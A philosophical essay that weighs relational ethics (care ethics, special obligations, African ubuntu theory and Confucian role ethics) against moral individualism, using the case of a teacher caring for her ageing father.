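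Friedman's view is too lenient for deciding whether a society has wronged someone. A contented serf may endorse his whole life and still have a complaint against a system that gave the lord control of it. Catriona Mackenzie has since proposed that autonomy has three dimensions: the opportunity to run one's life, the skills to do so, and the sense that one is entitled to do so. The Deferential Wife may have the skills but lack the other two. This account describes her better than simply calling her autonomous or not, and it lets us say that she has suffered an injustice without treating her as incompetent.

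The teacher differs from her even if she gives up the job to stay with her father, because she has ambitions of her own, gives them weight, and can explain to a friend why she set them aside.

### Does care invite exploitation?

A moral theory that praises devotion may encourage the people who already do most of the caring to do even more. Virginia Woolf mocked the Victorian ideal of the "angel in the house", who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. TESU's *Relational Ethics* stresses that families can also be places of abuse. Men in patriarchal societies often refuse care work because they find it demeaning.

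Noddings is most exposed to this objection, because her one-caring sets her own projects aside and the cared-for owes her little more than a response. Held answers that she evaluates relations rather than recommending devotion as such, and that a relation in which a wife gives and a husband takes is bad even if the wife is kind. She thinks people who care for each other well want something for both of them together, rather than acting for themselves or for the other person. She also wants justice within the family, including a fair division of the work.

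Kittay takes a different approach, because fair exchange is impossible when one party is an infant or a person like Sesha. Dependants have less power than their carers, which she thinks is harmless unless the carers abuse that power. But the carer is vulnerable too, because threatening to leave as a way of bargaining would put the dependant at risk. Kittay proposes a principle of *doulia*, under which society should give the carer something in return for her care, because the dependant cannot.

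Both replies work, but both rely on more than care. Held uses justice to tell a good relation from an exploitative one, and Kittay's principle requires a state that taxes strangers to pay carers. An individualist will notice that the person with a complaint in these cases is always a particular person, the wife or the worn-out daughter. Care is still needed, because justice can show that the daughter is doing too much but gives little guidance on how to look after her father well.

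### What care ethics can say about strangers

In 1984 Noddings wrote that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because the caring could never be completed in them unless she abandoned people she was already obliged to care for. Many readers thought this refuted her theory. She later gave more weight to "caring about", the concern we can have for people we will never meet, and saw it as a source of our sense of justice.

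Held thinks that relations of care can be weak as well as strong. People who learn at home to care about others can extend some of that concern to foreigners, and she doubts that anyone would respect the rights of strangers without caring about them at all. This is plausible as psychology, but the argument is flawed because a person who does not care about strangers still ought to respect their rights.

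Kittay's idea that everyone is "some mother's child" does better. To let a stranger starve is to treat as worthless someone whom somebody once had to feed, wash and protect, and I can recognise the value of that work because others did it for me. A foundling whom nobody ever loved is a difficult case. Kittay can say, surely rightly, that he deserved such care whether or not he got it. But then his claim rests on what every human child is owed rather than on any relation he actually had, and a normative individualist would happily endorse that.

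### McWhorter against the idea of the person

Most care ethicists want to correct the philosophical picture of the person, but McWhorter (2025), in *Unbecoming Persons*, asks whether we should be persons at all. She traces the history of the modern moral self and argues that our ideas of personhood emerged to sustain centuries of colonialism, slavery and environmental destruction. She thinks the strain people feel when they try to be good in the face of ecological crisis and injustice is part of the design. She rejects both self-interest and self-sacrifice because each assumes a separate self to serve or give up. She proposes instead an ethics of belonging, which accepts that we always depend on one another and on the Earth.

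McWhorter's rejection of both ideals is close to Held's view that people in a good relation are not choosing between themselves and others. McWhorter's history is harder to use as an argument. An idea that served slave-owners may still be true or useful, and abolitionists also appealed to this one when they insisted that enslaved people were persons. Married women in nineteenth-century England had to fight for a legal existence separate from their husbands', and Kittay has spent years arguing against philosophers who deny that people like Sesha are persons. The Deferential Wife has already given up her separate interests and depends on her husband for nearly everything. To explain what is wrong with her life, McWhorter has to say that the marriage harms this particular woman, which comes close to saying that she is a person with claims of her own.

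## Special ties and duties owed to someone

Since the 1970s, philosophers outside care ethics have also tried to give close ties moral weight while holding that individuals are the ones who ultimately matter. Much of this work responds to a remark by the British philosopher Bernard Williams.

### One thought too many

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would justify his saving her by the general principle that a man may save his wife in situations of this kind. Williams replied that if the man needs this principle to motivate him, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought that she was his wife would be enough.

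In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) tries to answer this complaint on behalf of consequentialists. He describes a devoted husband, John, who explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows better than anyone what his wife Anne needs. John's explanation is kind and sensible, but Anne might still be hurt, because he speaks of her as an opportunity to do good.

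Railton argues that a consequentialist can hold that the right act is whichever available act would do the most good, and still deny that people should always try to work out which act that is. Calculation can defeat its own purpose, as when a tennis player who thinks only about winning plays worse. Juan, the second husband in Railton's examples, says he does things for Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, he answers that nobody could have a marriage like theirs if everyone kept asking who was most in need. He normally acts for Linda's sake, but he would try to live differently if he no longer thought his life was morally defensible.

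Suppose Juan and Linda work in different cities and meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, though he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan were the kind of man who would have stayed home, he would also be less devoted to Linda, and he might have become more cynical and done less good over his whole life. Juan therefore has the character he ought to have, even though it sometimes leads him to knowingly do wrong.

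The philosopher Richard Arneson finds no contradiction in this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* objects that most people are reluctant to think that friendship inevitably involves wrongdoing, even wrongdoing for which nobody deserves blame. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton has misplaced the problem, which lies in the conditions on which a person would give up the relationship as well as in their motives. Railton has a partial answer, since every commitment has some conditions and few people would admire a husband who would stand by his wife whatever she did. But Juan's condition is unusual because Linda could lose him without having changed, if he could do enough good for strangers by living differently.

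Susan Wolf argued in 2012 that Williams's point applied beyond the moment of rescue. On her reading, a loving husband need not have calmly decided in advance that he would save his wife only if morality allowed it. If so, Railton has only moved the extra thought to another time. There is a good reason to keep that thought at some point, since a man who will do anything for his wife is dangerous to other people. But one can accept that love has moral limits without agreeing that those limits depend on the total amount of good.

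### Where special obligations come from

In Railton's theory, Juan's reasons to look after Linda all derive from a general reason to do good. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if, stated in general form, it does not refer to the person who has it. The language teacher's father is in pain, which gives anyone who can help an agent-neutral reason to do so. An agent-relative reason does refer to the person who has it, such as the teacher's reason to help him because he is *her* father.

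Suppose a woman who looks after her father could take a job abroad and use her salary to pay for two neighbours to stay at home with their own fathers. If what matters is that children look after their parents, she should leave, since two fathers would then have a child's care instead of one. If she has a special obligation to her father, the benefit to the other two does not replace her reason to care for him. Philosophers disagree about where such an obligation could come from, and duties to parents are a hard case because nobody agrees to be born into a family.

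One account holds that special duties arise from consent. Samuel Scheffler, who rejects this view, says it is motivated by the worry that people would otherwise be burdened by ties they never chose. The account fits promises and contracts well. Locke extended it to the duty to obey the law by arguing that people who enjoy a country's protection tacitly consent to its laws. But A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if people know that they are being asked, know how to refuse, and can refuse without severe consequences. A child who eats the dinner her father cooks meets none of these conditions, so by this standard she has not consented to owe him anything.

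Consent theorists can also count commitments that build up gradually, as they do between friends who never promise each other anything. An adult daughter who has stayed close to her father may have made a commitment of this kind. Jeske (2016), in *Filial duties*, argues on different grounds that closeness matters more than parenthood. She thinks children may owe their parents gratitude, but their most significant obligations come from intimacy with their parents, if they have it. On either view, a daughter who stopped calling at eighteen owes her father less than one who calls every Sunday. Some will accept this, but others will object that a daughter cannot escape a duty by neglecting it.

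A second account bases special duties on the good that one person does for another. Perhaps the teacher owes her father for raising her. But if this were a debt, parents would be owed more for a sickly child than for a healthy one, and a rich daughter could pay it off with a cheque and never visit. Gratitude is a better description, although it usually calls for thanks and some return, not for giving up a career. Simon Keller rejected both explanations in 2006 and proposed that parents and children can give each other special goods they cannot get from anyone else. Being the only person who can give someone an important good is a reason to give it, and Keller thinks the relationship strengthens this reason.

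The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether Keller's view collapses into consequentialism. A confused father might mistake a kind nurse for his daughter and be just as happy with her. If the daughter's duty were only to make him happy, the nurse could take it over. Keller can answer that the good is the daughter's company, not the father's belief that he has it. This seems right, but then we cannot describe the good without mentioning the relationship.

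Scheffler thinks that obligations can come from the relationship itself. His argument in "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997) has three steps:

1. We have good reason to value some of our relationships for their own sake, and not only as a means to something else.
2. To value a relationship in this way is partly to see it as a source of special obligations.
3. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having special obligations.

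This account explains duties to parents well, because a person can have reason to value a tie she never chose. It also deals with the problem that defeated Bradley's ethics of stations, because a slave has no reason to value his relationship with his master, and a daughter may have none to value her relationship with a father who abused her.

A critic can still ask why having reason to see ourselves as obligated means that we are obligated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also imagines neighbours who start a reading group and declare that everyone on their side of town belongs to it. The group may be worth valuing, but nobody does wrong by staying at home. Niko Kolodny's account of relationships provides a reply to this example. He holds that a personal relationship consists of a history of attitudes and actions between particular people, whom nobody else could replace. Thirty years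 as someone's daughter is a relationship in this sense, but being on a list of members is not.

Keller raised a more serious difficulty in 2013. If I save my friend from drowning because of our friendship, my reason seems to be about the friendship when it should be about my friend. But if the reason lies only in my friend's own value or need, it applies equally to a drowning stranger. Several philosophers, including Seth Lazar and Errol Lord, therefore treat relationships as intensifiers. The father's need gives everyone a reason to help him, and the teacher's reason is stronger because she is his daughter. This fits Williams's rescuer, whose thought "it's my wife" is about both a person and a relation. It works less well for loyalty, because we have no general reason to be loyal to everyone, so friendship has no such reason to strengthen.

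People outside a relationship may also object. If rich people owe more to their rich friends, the poor get less help, though they need it more. Defenders of special obligations answer that these obligations add to what we owe strangers without reducing it. That is a good answer as long as people do what they owe to strangers, but someone with limited time and money will often have to choose between helping friends and helping strangers.

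### Wronging someone

Suppose the teacher promised to drive her father to hospital on Monday and then forgot. Anyone may say that she acted wrongly, but she wronged only him. He can complain on his own behalf and forgive her, and before Monday he could have released her from the promise. Philosophers call such a duty directed, because one person owes it to another. We owe some directed duties to everyone, such as the duty not to step on a stranger's foot, so these are not special obligations. Other duties are not directed at all. Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, points out that we ought not to treat the *Mona Lisa* as disposable, although we owe the painting nothing.

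T. M. Scanlon, Stephen Darwall and R. Jay Wallace each put duties owed to someone at the centre of morality. Under Scanlon's test of what people could reasonably reject, people can object only on their own behalf, so the football viewers cannot combine their complaints against Jones. Scanlon thinks we have reason to care about justifying our conduct to others because doing so lets us live with them in a relation of mutual recognition, which he compares to friendship, though it is much less personal.

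In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall gives the example of my stepping on your foot. Your pain is a reason for anyone to want my foot moved. But you can also demand that I move it, which gives me a reason that comes from your authority over me as an equal. Wallace argues in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that moral obligations in general correspond to claims that particular people have against us, so violating an obligation gives the person with the claim grounds for resentment. On these views individuals hold the claims, and normative individualists can accept them. But the views also show that justifying a rule *to* someone is itself a relation between two people.

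Scheffler doubts that Scanlon's relation of mutual recognition explains anything. If John owes his friend Lou a visit in hospital, their friendship explains why. Nothing similar connects me to a stranger in another country whom I will never meet. *Moral friends?* (2022) illustrates one of Scheffler's objections with Jane, whom its author, Vandieken, has met once, at a party. He hopes they will become friends, and this gives him a reason to visit when he hears that she is in hospital. But Jane cannot blame him if he stays at home, because they are not friends yet. Scheffler thinks mutual recognition is also a relationship that we hope to achieve, so it cannot be the source of duties we already have.

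Vandieken replies that Scheffler confuses a relationship with the ideal for that relationship. A bad friend is still a friend, but falls short of what friendship requires. Similarly, two rational agents already stand in a moral relationship, and mutual recognition is the ideal by which we judge how well they are doing. Scheffler also says relationships usually need a shared history, but fellow citizens owe each other things without ever meeting, and so do scientists in distant laboratories working on the same vaccine.

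Wallace further objected in 2011 that nationality shapes how people see themselves, but nobody feels tied to others merely because they are all rational. Vandieken answers that we are all vulnerable to one another's disregard, and takes an example from the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat. An asylum seeker in Germany asks a public health officer for a medical note so that he can have surgery on his injured leg. The officer refuses, explaining that the leg need not heal because the man isn't allowed to work. Both the refusal and the explanation injure him, and repeated treatment like this could destroy his self-respect.

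The example shows that strangers' attitudes matter to us, but it may not show that a relationship explains our duties. The officer's remark is insulting because he already owes the man respect. Vandieken answers this worry with a comparison. Citizens of two countries may have the same right to free expression, but each depends on fellow citizens, not foreigners, to respect it. Vandieken's critic can answer that they depend on fellow citizens because fellow citizens are the ones who owe them this respect, so the duty still explains the vulnerability. Vandieken also says that the moral relationship exists simply because we are rational agents. A status individualist would start from the same fact, and it is hard to see what calling it a relationship adds.

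### Does moral status depend on relations?

A relationship among rational agents may also leave out Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends moral individualism, a view he shares with James Rachels. Rachels held that how we may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not on the groups he belongs to. McMahan accepts that being someone's parent gives a person special reasons, but only agent-relative ones. He thinks everyone's reasons not to kill or harm a being come from its intrinsic properties, a view called status individualism.

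It follows that a human being with the same mental capacities as an animal has the same moral status as that animal. If we may kill the animal to save several people, we may also kill the human being, provided neither has special ties to anyone. Most people find this appalling. The argument can also be used to support treating animals much better than we do.

One common reply is that Sesha belongs to a species whose normal members can reason. McMahan asks us to suppose that human beings are born with original sin and deserve hell for it, but that God created one woman without it. A just God would not send her to hell for what is normal in her species. Others say that human beings stand in a special relation to one another, as family members do. McMahan answers that such a relation would give reasons only to human beings. On his view, Martians could treat Sesha as they would treat an animal,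 though they should respect her family's feelings, as they should respect people's feelings about their pets.

Kittay argues that species membership matters because human beings share a form of life, with its own hopes, fears and ways of knowing the world. McMahan replies that people with the most severe impairments cannot share all of this, and that some dogs take a larger part in human life than they do. Kittay doubts that we can ever be certain that a human being has only an animal's capacities.

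Cora Diamond, who writes in the tradition of Wittgenstein, rejects the search for a property that gives people their status. She thinks that merely being human has a role in moral thought unlike that of rationality or the capacity to feel. On her view, a sense of the mystery of human life and its uncertain end binds us to each other, a bond that includes the dead, the unborn and people who cannot speak. Many of us do see other people this way, but some don't. McMahan makes a related point against Stephen Mulhall, another Wittgensteinian. If our practice of recognising disabled people gave them their status, they would have had a lower status when societies shut them away in dismal institutions. Diamond can say that those societies lacked moral imagination. But then there was something about these people that others failed to see, and the individualist will ask what it was.

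Bell (2023), in *Against Moral Individualism*, attacks the link that McMahan makes between status and agent-neutral reasons. The argument runs as follows:

1. A being's moral status gives reasons to everyone, so whatever grounds status must give rise to agent-neutral reasons.
2. Moral individualists say that only intrinsic properties can do this, and that relations give only agent-relative reasons.
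3. But on both of the main ways of defining agent-neutral reasons, some morally important relations turn out to give them too.
4. So individualists have not shown that relations cannot ground moral status.

The difference between "my child" and "someone's child" helps to explain the third step. Sesha is Kittay's child, which gives Kittay a reason that refers to Kittay herself. Sesha is also *someone's* child. This too is a fact about a relation, but it could give anyone a reason, and we can state it without mentioning the person who has the reason. McMahan could answer that this second reason is indirect and concerns the parent's feelings. To reply, a critic has to show that we owe the child better treatment for her own sake.

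Delon supports part of the relational critic's case. A painting's history or a forest's rarity gives everyone a reason to preserve it, although history and rarity are not intrinsic properties. Delon admits that this doesn't give paintings moral status, because nothing is good or bad for them. So he turns to beings that have a good of their own, and argues that an animal's vulnerability depends partly on its relations. A dog bred to depend on people may have a claim to help, even from a passer-by, that a wolf lacks. A status individualist could reply that both animals have the same moral status and the dog just needs more help.

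Bell's argument removes one popular reason for believing status individualism. Bell also concludes that moral individualist accounts are false, but to establish this a critic has to name a relation that gives a being status and does not exclude anyone who should have it. The relation of being "someone's child" has trouble including a foundling whom nobody ever loved. A theory such as Metz's avoids that problem because it starts from a being's capacity for relationships.

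The dispute may matter less in practice than either side assumes. Barclay (2023), in *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality*, argues that people with severe cognitive disabilities suffer injustice mainly because others treat them as social inferiors. She thinks settling their moral status is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that this treatment should change.

### An answer or a concession?

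Whether individualists have answered their relational critics depends on which account of special obligations they accept. Those who derive every special obligation from consent or from the good done can keep strict individualism, but they have trouble explaining why the teacher owes her father more than she owes other old people who need her just as much. Scheffler and Kolodny can explain it, but they have to give up strict individualism, because they agree with the critics that a relation can give a person reasons that neither her consent nor anyone's needs can fully account for. On the intensifier view, the relation adds weight to a need that was already there, which is a milder form of the same concession.

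Normative individualism survives, and it can use directed duties to explain well how the teacher might rightly leave. If her father sincerely tells her to take the job, he gives up much of his claim on her time, and her pupils can release her from a promise to teach them until the summer. No one can release her in the same way on behalf of the language. If she still has a reason to keep the language alive after everyone who speaks it has told her to go, that reason is not a duty she owes to any of them.

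## African and Confucian relational ethics

Scheffler, Kolodny and other writers on special obligations take persons as given and ask what obligations their relationships add. Many philosophers who draw on African and Confucian traditions first ask how someone becomes a person at all. If the language teacher is who she is only through her relationships with her father, her pupils and her town, perhaps we cannot describe her apart from them before asking what she owes them.

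### Is personhood earned?

In *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti summed up the traditional African view of the person as "I am because we are". Southern Africans have a similar maxim, that a person is a person through other persons, and call the quality it recommends *ubuntu*, a Nguni word meaning roughly "humanness". Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, described people with ubuntu as generous, hospitable and compassionate. The maxim can be read as a description of how people depend on a community for their identity or as an instruction to support one another. The description alone does not justify the instruction, for the same reason that Bradley could not infer "I should fill my place in society" from "society formed me".

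In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that Western philosophers usually define a person by a feature that a being either has or lacks, such as a soul, reason or memory. In the African view he described, people have to achieve personhood and can fail at it. They achieve it "in direct proportion as one participates in communal life" (quoted in Metz 2025, *Duties to Oneself in the Light of African Values*). Menkiti pointed out that people in societies with this view mourn a small child briefly but give an elder a long and elaborate funeral. He also noted that English speakers readily call a newborn "it" but would never say this of an adult.

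Menkiti also thought that we owe duties of justice to persons. If so, we seem to owe less to an infant, or to an adult whom the community considers a failure. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejected this view in 1992. He noted that Akan speakers may say of a cruel man that "he is not a person", but they are condemning his conduct, and nobody concludes that others may rob him. In his view, a child is a person from birth, and people can gain or lose good character and social standing but have rights regardless.

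Gyekye agreed that people need a community to flourish, but he denied that it wholly makes them who they are. In his view, they also have reason, a moral sense and the ability to choose, so they can "take a distanced view of communal values and practices" and revise them. He called his position moderate communitarianism.

The dispute would largely disappear if Menkiti were describing virtue and Gyekye were describing moral status, since people can become better through communal life and still have moral status from the start. But Menkiti cannot easily accept this reconciliation, because he ties justice to earned personhood. Gyekye's view handles infants better, but he gives the claims of the community and the individual equal standing and allows a serious communal need to override a right, without saying how serious the need must be. If the teacher's neighbours say that a daughter who leaves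 her father is not a person, Gyekye can treat this as a reproach and insist that she keeps her right to leave. He would find it harder to say whether she keeps that right when the town's language depends on her.

### Metz's principle of right action

Metz wanted to turn sayings like Mbiti's into a principle that could compete with Kant's and the utilitarians'. He published the first version in 2007, and a revised text appears in Ukpokolo's collection *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017). He tested readings of ubuntu against twelve moral judgements. Six are common in both Africa and the West, including that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money, to rape or to break promises for small gains. He thinks the other six are more common in Africa than in the West, including preferences for consensus over majority rule, reconciliation over retribution, and sharing by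 need over sharing by individual rights.

| What ubuntu requires | Metz's objection |
|---|---|
| Respecting human life | Many lies and broken promises threaten nobody's life |
| Promoting well-being | It could justify secret theft or discrimination for the greater good |
| Promoting well-being without violating rights | Competition and majority rule may raise welfare more than cooperation and consensus |
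| Perfecting oneself through good relations with others | It could justify killing someone for a kidney, since one must stay alive to go on perfecting oneself |
| Solidarity with threatened groups | It leaves out promises and rituals that do nothing for the poor |
| Producing harmony | It is too vague until we know what harmony is |

Metz chose the last reading and made it more precise, arguing that harmony combines two kinds of relationship. In a relationship of identity, people think of themselves as a "we", accept one another as members, and coordinate their conduct to reach shared ends. In a relationship of solidarity, they help one another for the other's sake and feel glad or sorry depending on how the other fares.

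Identity and solidarity can each exist without the other. The party that enforced apartheid had a strong shared identity, and it was worth dissolving. To illustrate solidarity without identity, Metz imagines two strangers in separate rooms, each pressing a button that brings the other some benefit. Each knows he is helping someone, but neither knows who is helping him. They care about each other but do not share a life. Metz thinks solidarity matters more than identity and that the two together are best. He calls the combination friendliness, or love in a broad sense.

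Metz's 2007 principle was that an action is right just insofar as it promotes relationships of this kind. But a duty to produce as much harmony as possible may require treating one person terribly to bring others together, which is the fault that Rawls and Nozick found in utilitarianism. Metz saw this and said the theory needed restrictions. *A Relational Moral Theory* (Metz 2022) defends the mature version, in which people must respect one another's capacity for communal relationship but need not maximise the relationships themselves. Metz had argued in an earlier article that violations of human rights are extreme ways of degrading this capacity. He can therefore protect individuals without the separate list of rights that Gyekye adds.

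The change also explains why unfriendly acts are sometimes right. In Metz's example, a peacekeeper shoots attackers who are trying to kill a woman because of her ethnicity. Shooting them is unfriendly, but respect for people's capacity to commune allows an unfriendly act in response to a more unfriendly one.

In Metz's theory, existing relationships give an agent further reasons to help. Edwin Etieyibo, one of his critics, objects that a textbook for a poor stranger matters more than a toy or new shoes for one's own son. Metz (2025) replies in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* that the answer depends on whether the boy has other toys and whether his old shoes have worn through. He thinks parents may sometimes meet a child's moderate needs before a stranger's urgent ones. He would also give the teacher an extra reason to help her own father. She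 has no such direct reason to preserve her language, because Metz bases duties on beings that can commune with us. She could still owe it to the old speakers to keep alive a way of life they share with her.

### A man and a dog in a fire

Metz bases moral status on the same capacity in a chapter of Tosam and Masitera's collection *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023). A being that can identify with others and show them solidarity is a possible *subject* of communal relationship and has full moral status, or dignity. A being that cannot do this, but that we can identify with and show solidarity to, is only a possible *object*. It has partial status, which is higher the more fully we can commune with it. Metz thinks this explains why a chimpanzee matters more than a cat and a cat more than a worm.

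Suppose a fire traps a man with severe dementia and a healthy dog, and a firefighter can save only one. Neither has family or friends, neither can reason or cooperate, and both would enjoy the rest of their lives equally.

A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain has no reason to prefer the man to the dog, and would have to choose the dog if it had slightly more enjoyment ahead. A Kantian who bases moral status on the capacity to reason owes neither of them anything for their own sake. Most people reject both verdicts, and so does Metz, who reaches his conclusion in four steps.

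1. Neither the man nor the dog can be a subject of communal relationship, so each has partial status.
2. The degree of that status depends on how far we can commune with each, given our nature and his.
3. Human beings can share a sense of togetherness with the man, and understand and further his aims, more fully than they can with the dog.
4. So the man has the higher status, and when urgent interests conflict, his come first. The dog still matters for its own sake.

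The third step is the weakest. Darrel Moellendorf argues that people seem to cooperate with some animals in ways that are impossible with humans in this condition, and that Metz infers what we *can* do from what we usually do. Metz replies that what people do often and intensely is evidence of what they can readily do, and that such a man's biological, psychological and social nature is more like ours than any animal's is. His reply is plausible for people in general but less so for a shepherd who has worked with the same dog for ten years. If Metz answers that the shepherd is unusual and that we should consider what humans are typically like, he comes closer to saying that the man counts for more because he is human, an argument that McMahan has already attacked.

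A drawback of Metz's view is that it places the man above the dog but below people who can still commune as subjects. Eva Kittay, who insists on her daughter Sesha's equality, would not accept this lower status for anyone. Whether Sesha would count as a subject depends on how much cooperation requires. Metz has said that it requires an agent to be aware of another mind and to restrain her own inclinations in order to advance what she takes to be the other's ends. Someone can give and enjoy affection without being able to do that.

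### Does Metz value the person or the relationship?

In *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, Molefe (2017) applies to Metz an objection that Keller raised about friendship. If my daughter is drowning, I should be thinking of her, not of our relationship as parent and child. Molefe adds that Metz himself rejects the self-perfection reading of ubuntu partly because it gives the wrong reason for helping people, which is that helping makes the helper better, when the right reason is that it is good for them. Molefe thinks this objection also counts against Metz's own view.

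The objection is effective against Metz's 2007 principle, in which relationships are the good to be promoted, but less effective against his later one. Replying to a different critic, Anthony Oyowe, Metz explained that he recognises a single basic good, human dignity, which consists in the capacity for communal relationship. The daughter has this capacity herself, so a father who respects it is responding to her. A stranger who rescues her from the river respects it too, which answers Molefe's complaint that the stranger's rescue would not fully count as right. Molefe could still say that "she is able to commune" is an odd thing for a rescuer to think. But "she is rational" would be just as odd, and Kantians can hold that rationality grounds dignity without claiming that rescuers think about it.

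The reply, however, brings Metz closer to the individualists. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Explaining fragility requires mentioning a blow, but fragility is a property of the glass alone. A person's capacity to love seems to be similar. A status individualist could accept it as an intrinsic property, and Metz would then disagree with Kant only about which property counts. His theory is more clearly relational for beings with partial status. How much a dog matters depends on what human beings are able to share with it, which is not a fact about the dog alone.

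Molefe also objects that Metz leaves no room for giving priority to one's own projects. He imagines having just enough money to pay for either his own doctorate or a friend's first degree. Paying for the friend expresses both identity and solidarity, while paying for himself seems to express neither. Molefe thinks a sound theory must at least sometimes let him choose the doctorate simply because it is his. Metz's best answer is that a person owes herself friendly treatment because she also has the capacity to commune, and that she must balance this duty against what she owes others. He also suggests that a hermit may have a right to be left alone even if she is wrong to withdraw. These additions are useful, but Molefe wanted permission to care about his own life without having to justify it as a kind of friendship, and a duty to be good to oneself doesn't quite provide that.

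### Is the contrast with the West real?

In *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, Andanda and Düwell doubt that Metz's main opponents are individualists in any clear sense. On their reading, Kant asks what a vulnerable and fallible agent must accept when she reflects on her ability to act. She discovers laws that she shares with all other agents, and people form a community by recognising one another's rights. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick asked what is best from "the point of view of the Universe", which does not sound individualist either. They add that Metz compares unlike things, since Kant left a body of texts, whereas scholars have reconstructed ubuntu from mainly unwritten sources, partly with Western categories. They also cite Molefe's view that African moralities are fundamentally about individuals.

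Their point about method is fair, but it does not settle the matter. Sidgwick considers everyone's good impartially, but the only good he finds is the happiness of particular conscious beings, which makes him a value individualist in the sense at issue here. They have a stronger case with Kant, as Metz has partly conceded. But Kant bases each person's dignity on that person's own rational nature, which is the claim Metz disputes.

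Metz uses "African" and "Western" for ideas that are prominent in a tradition, without claiming that everyone there holds them or that nobody elsewhere does. He argues that shared principles often give too little guidance when we need it. Nearly every tradition has the Golden Rule, but it gives little help when a burden must fall on someone. People who agree about human dignity still disagree about euthanasia, because some base dignity on being alive, others on autonomy, and Metz on the capacity to love and be loved.

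Etieyibo, by contrast, calls Metz's selective use of African ideas cultural imperialism. Metz replies that every tradition has something to learn, and cites some African writers' approval of separate schooling and work for girls. In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) argues that Metz is inconsistent in what he leaves out. Metz declines to base ethics on traditional metaphysics, which includes ancestors and a life force, because he thinks no moral conclusion follows from claims about what exists. But he derives a person's moral status from one of her properties, which Flikschuh argues is also moral metaphysics. Metz can still defend omitting ancestors on the ground that few people elsewhere believe in them, which is a point about persuasion rather than logic.

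### The person as the sum of her roles

Like many African writers, Confucians value harmony, but they understand it as a balance of differences rather than agreement. In the *Zuo Commentary*, an early Chinese chronicle, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which a cook balances different ingredients. He likens a courtier who approves whatever his lord approves to someone who seasons water with water. For Yan Ying, harmony requires ministers to point out what is wrong with the ruler's plans. Metz, by contrast, considers unanimous agreement the most intense form of shared identity in politics.

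The American philosophers Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames draw on Confucian texts in works such as Ames's *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011) and Rosemont's *Against Individualism* (2015). They argue that a person is the sum of the roles she lives, as daughter, sister, teacher, neighbour and friend, and that no self would remain if all these roles were taken away. Their view is more radical than Sandel's, which holds that some attachments partly constitute a person.

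In Rosemont and Ames's account of Confucian ethics, words like "mother" and "teacher" already carry standards, so knowing that someone is a mother tells us a good deal about how she should act. When asked about government, Confucius answered that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. People first learn to live well in the family, through *xiao*, usually translated "filial piety", which Rosemont and Ames call "family reverence". They then extend what they have learned to others. The highest quality, *ren*, often translated "benevolence" or "humaneness", is on this reading a way of acting well with particular people, and nobody could have it alone.

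This account captures how much of a life consists of relationships. It can also explain why people are not interchangeable, since nobody else has exactly the teacher's set of relationships. It is less convincing about what a person is apart from her roles. Two sisters with the same parents, the same trade and similar friends may differ in temperament, and that difference partly explains how each lives her roles. A refugee who has lost everyone she knew must still exist as a person in order to be bereaved. Rosemont and Ames can answer that death and distance do not end these roles, since Confucians keep duties to the dead and the refugee is still her mother's daughter. That is a good reply about family, but it does not work for a job or citizenship she has lost.

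### How can a daughter criticise her role?

If a person is nothing more than her roles, she seems to have no independent basis for judging them. Confucian texts describe a practice for such judgment called *jian*, or remonstrance, in which a child or minister tells a superior that he is doing wrong. The texts disagree about how far remonstrance should go.

The *Analects*, the early collection of Confucius's sayings, allows children to remonstrate gently with their parents, but if the parents will not listen, the children should stay respectful and not defy them. When a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replies that among his own people, fathers cover for sons and sons for fathers.

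The *Classic of Family Reverence* (*Xiaojing*) goes further, requiring a son to argue with his father when the father is about to do wrong. When a disciple asks whether a son who obeys his father's every command is filial, Confucius indignantly replies that a father whose son argues with him will not sink into wrongdoing. In the Tang dynasty, a woman named Zheng wrote a companion text for women, in which pupils ask the same question about wives and husbands and get the same indignant answer.

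In the *Book of Rites*, a minister who has remonstrated three times without success leaves his lord, but a son who has done so follows his parents, weeping. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, allowed subjects a stronger response, on the grounds that a king who destroys what kingship is for is no longer a king. Asked about the killing of the tyrant Zhou, he said he had heard of the punishment of an outcast called Zhou, but not of the murder of a ruler.

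Xunzi, the third great early Confucian, gave the boldest defense of disobedience. The book that bears his name advises following the Way rather than one's ruler, and what is right rather than one's father. It says a son should disobey if obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or make him behave like a beast.

These texts show that a person can criticise someone from within a role. Suppose the teacher's father insists that she abandon her pupils in the middle of term, though she has promised to finish it. She can tell him that he is asking her to do wrong, and she is a better daughter for saying so, because her role includes concern for his character and is more than doing what he wants.

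Criticising the role itself is harder. In the earlier case, the town expects daughters, but never sons, to give up their work for ageing parents. If the daughter's father is kind and reasonable, she has nothing to reproach him for. Rosemont and Ames would deny that roles are fixed job descriptions, and would say that fathers and daughters remake them as they live them. The daughter can also use what she knows from her other roles. As a sister she can ask why her brother is exempt, and as a teacher she knows what the girls in her class could become. Following Confucius's rule not to impose on others what you would not want yourself, she can ask her brother whether he would want to give up his own work.

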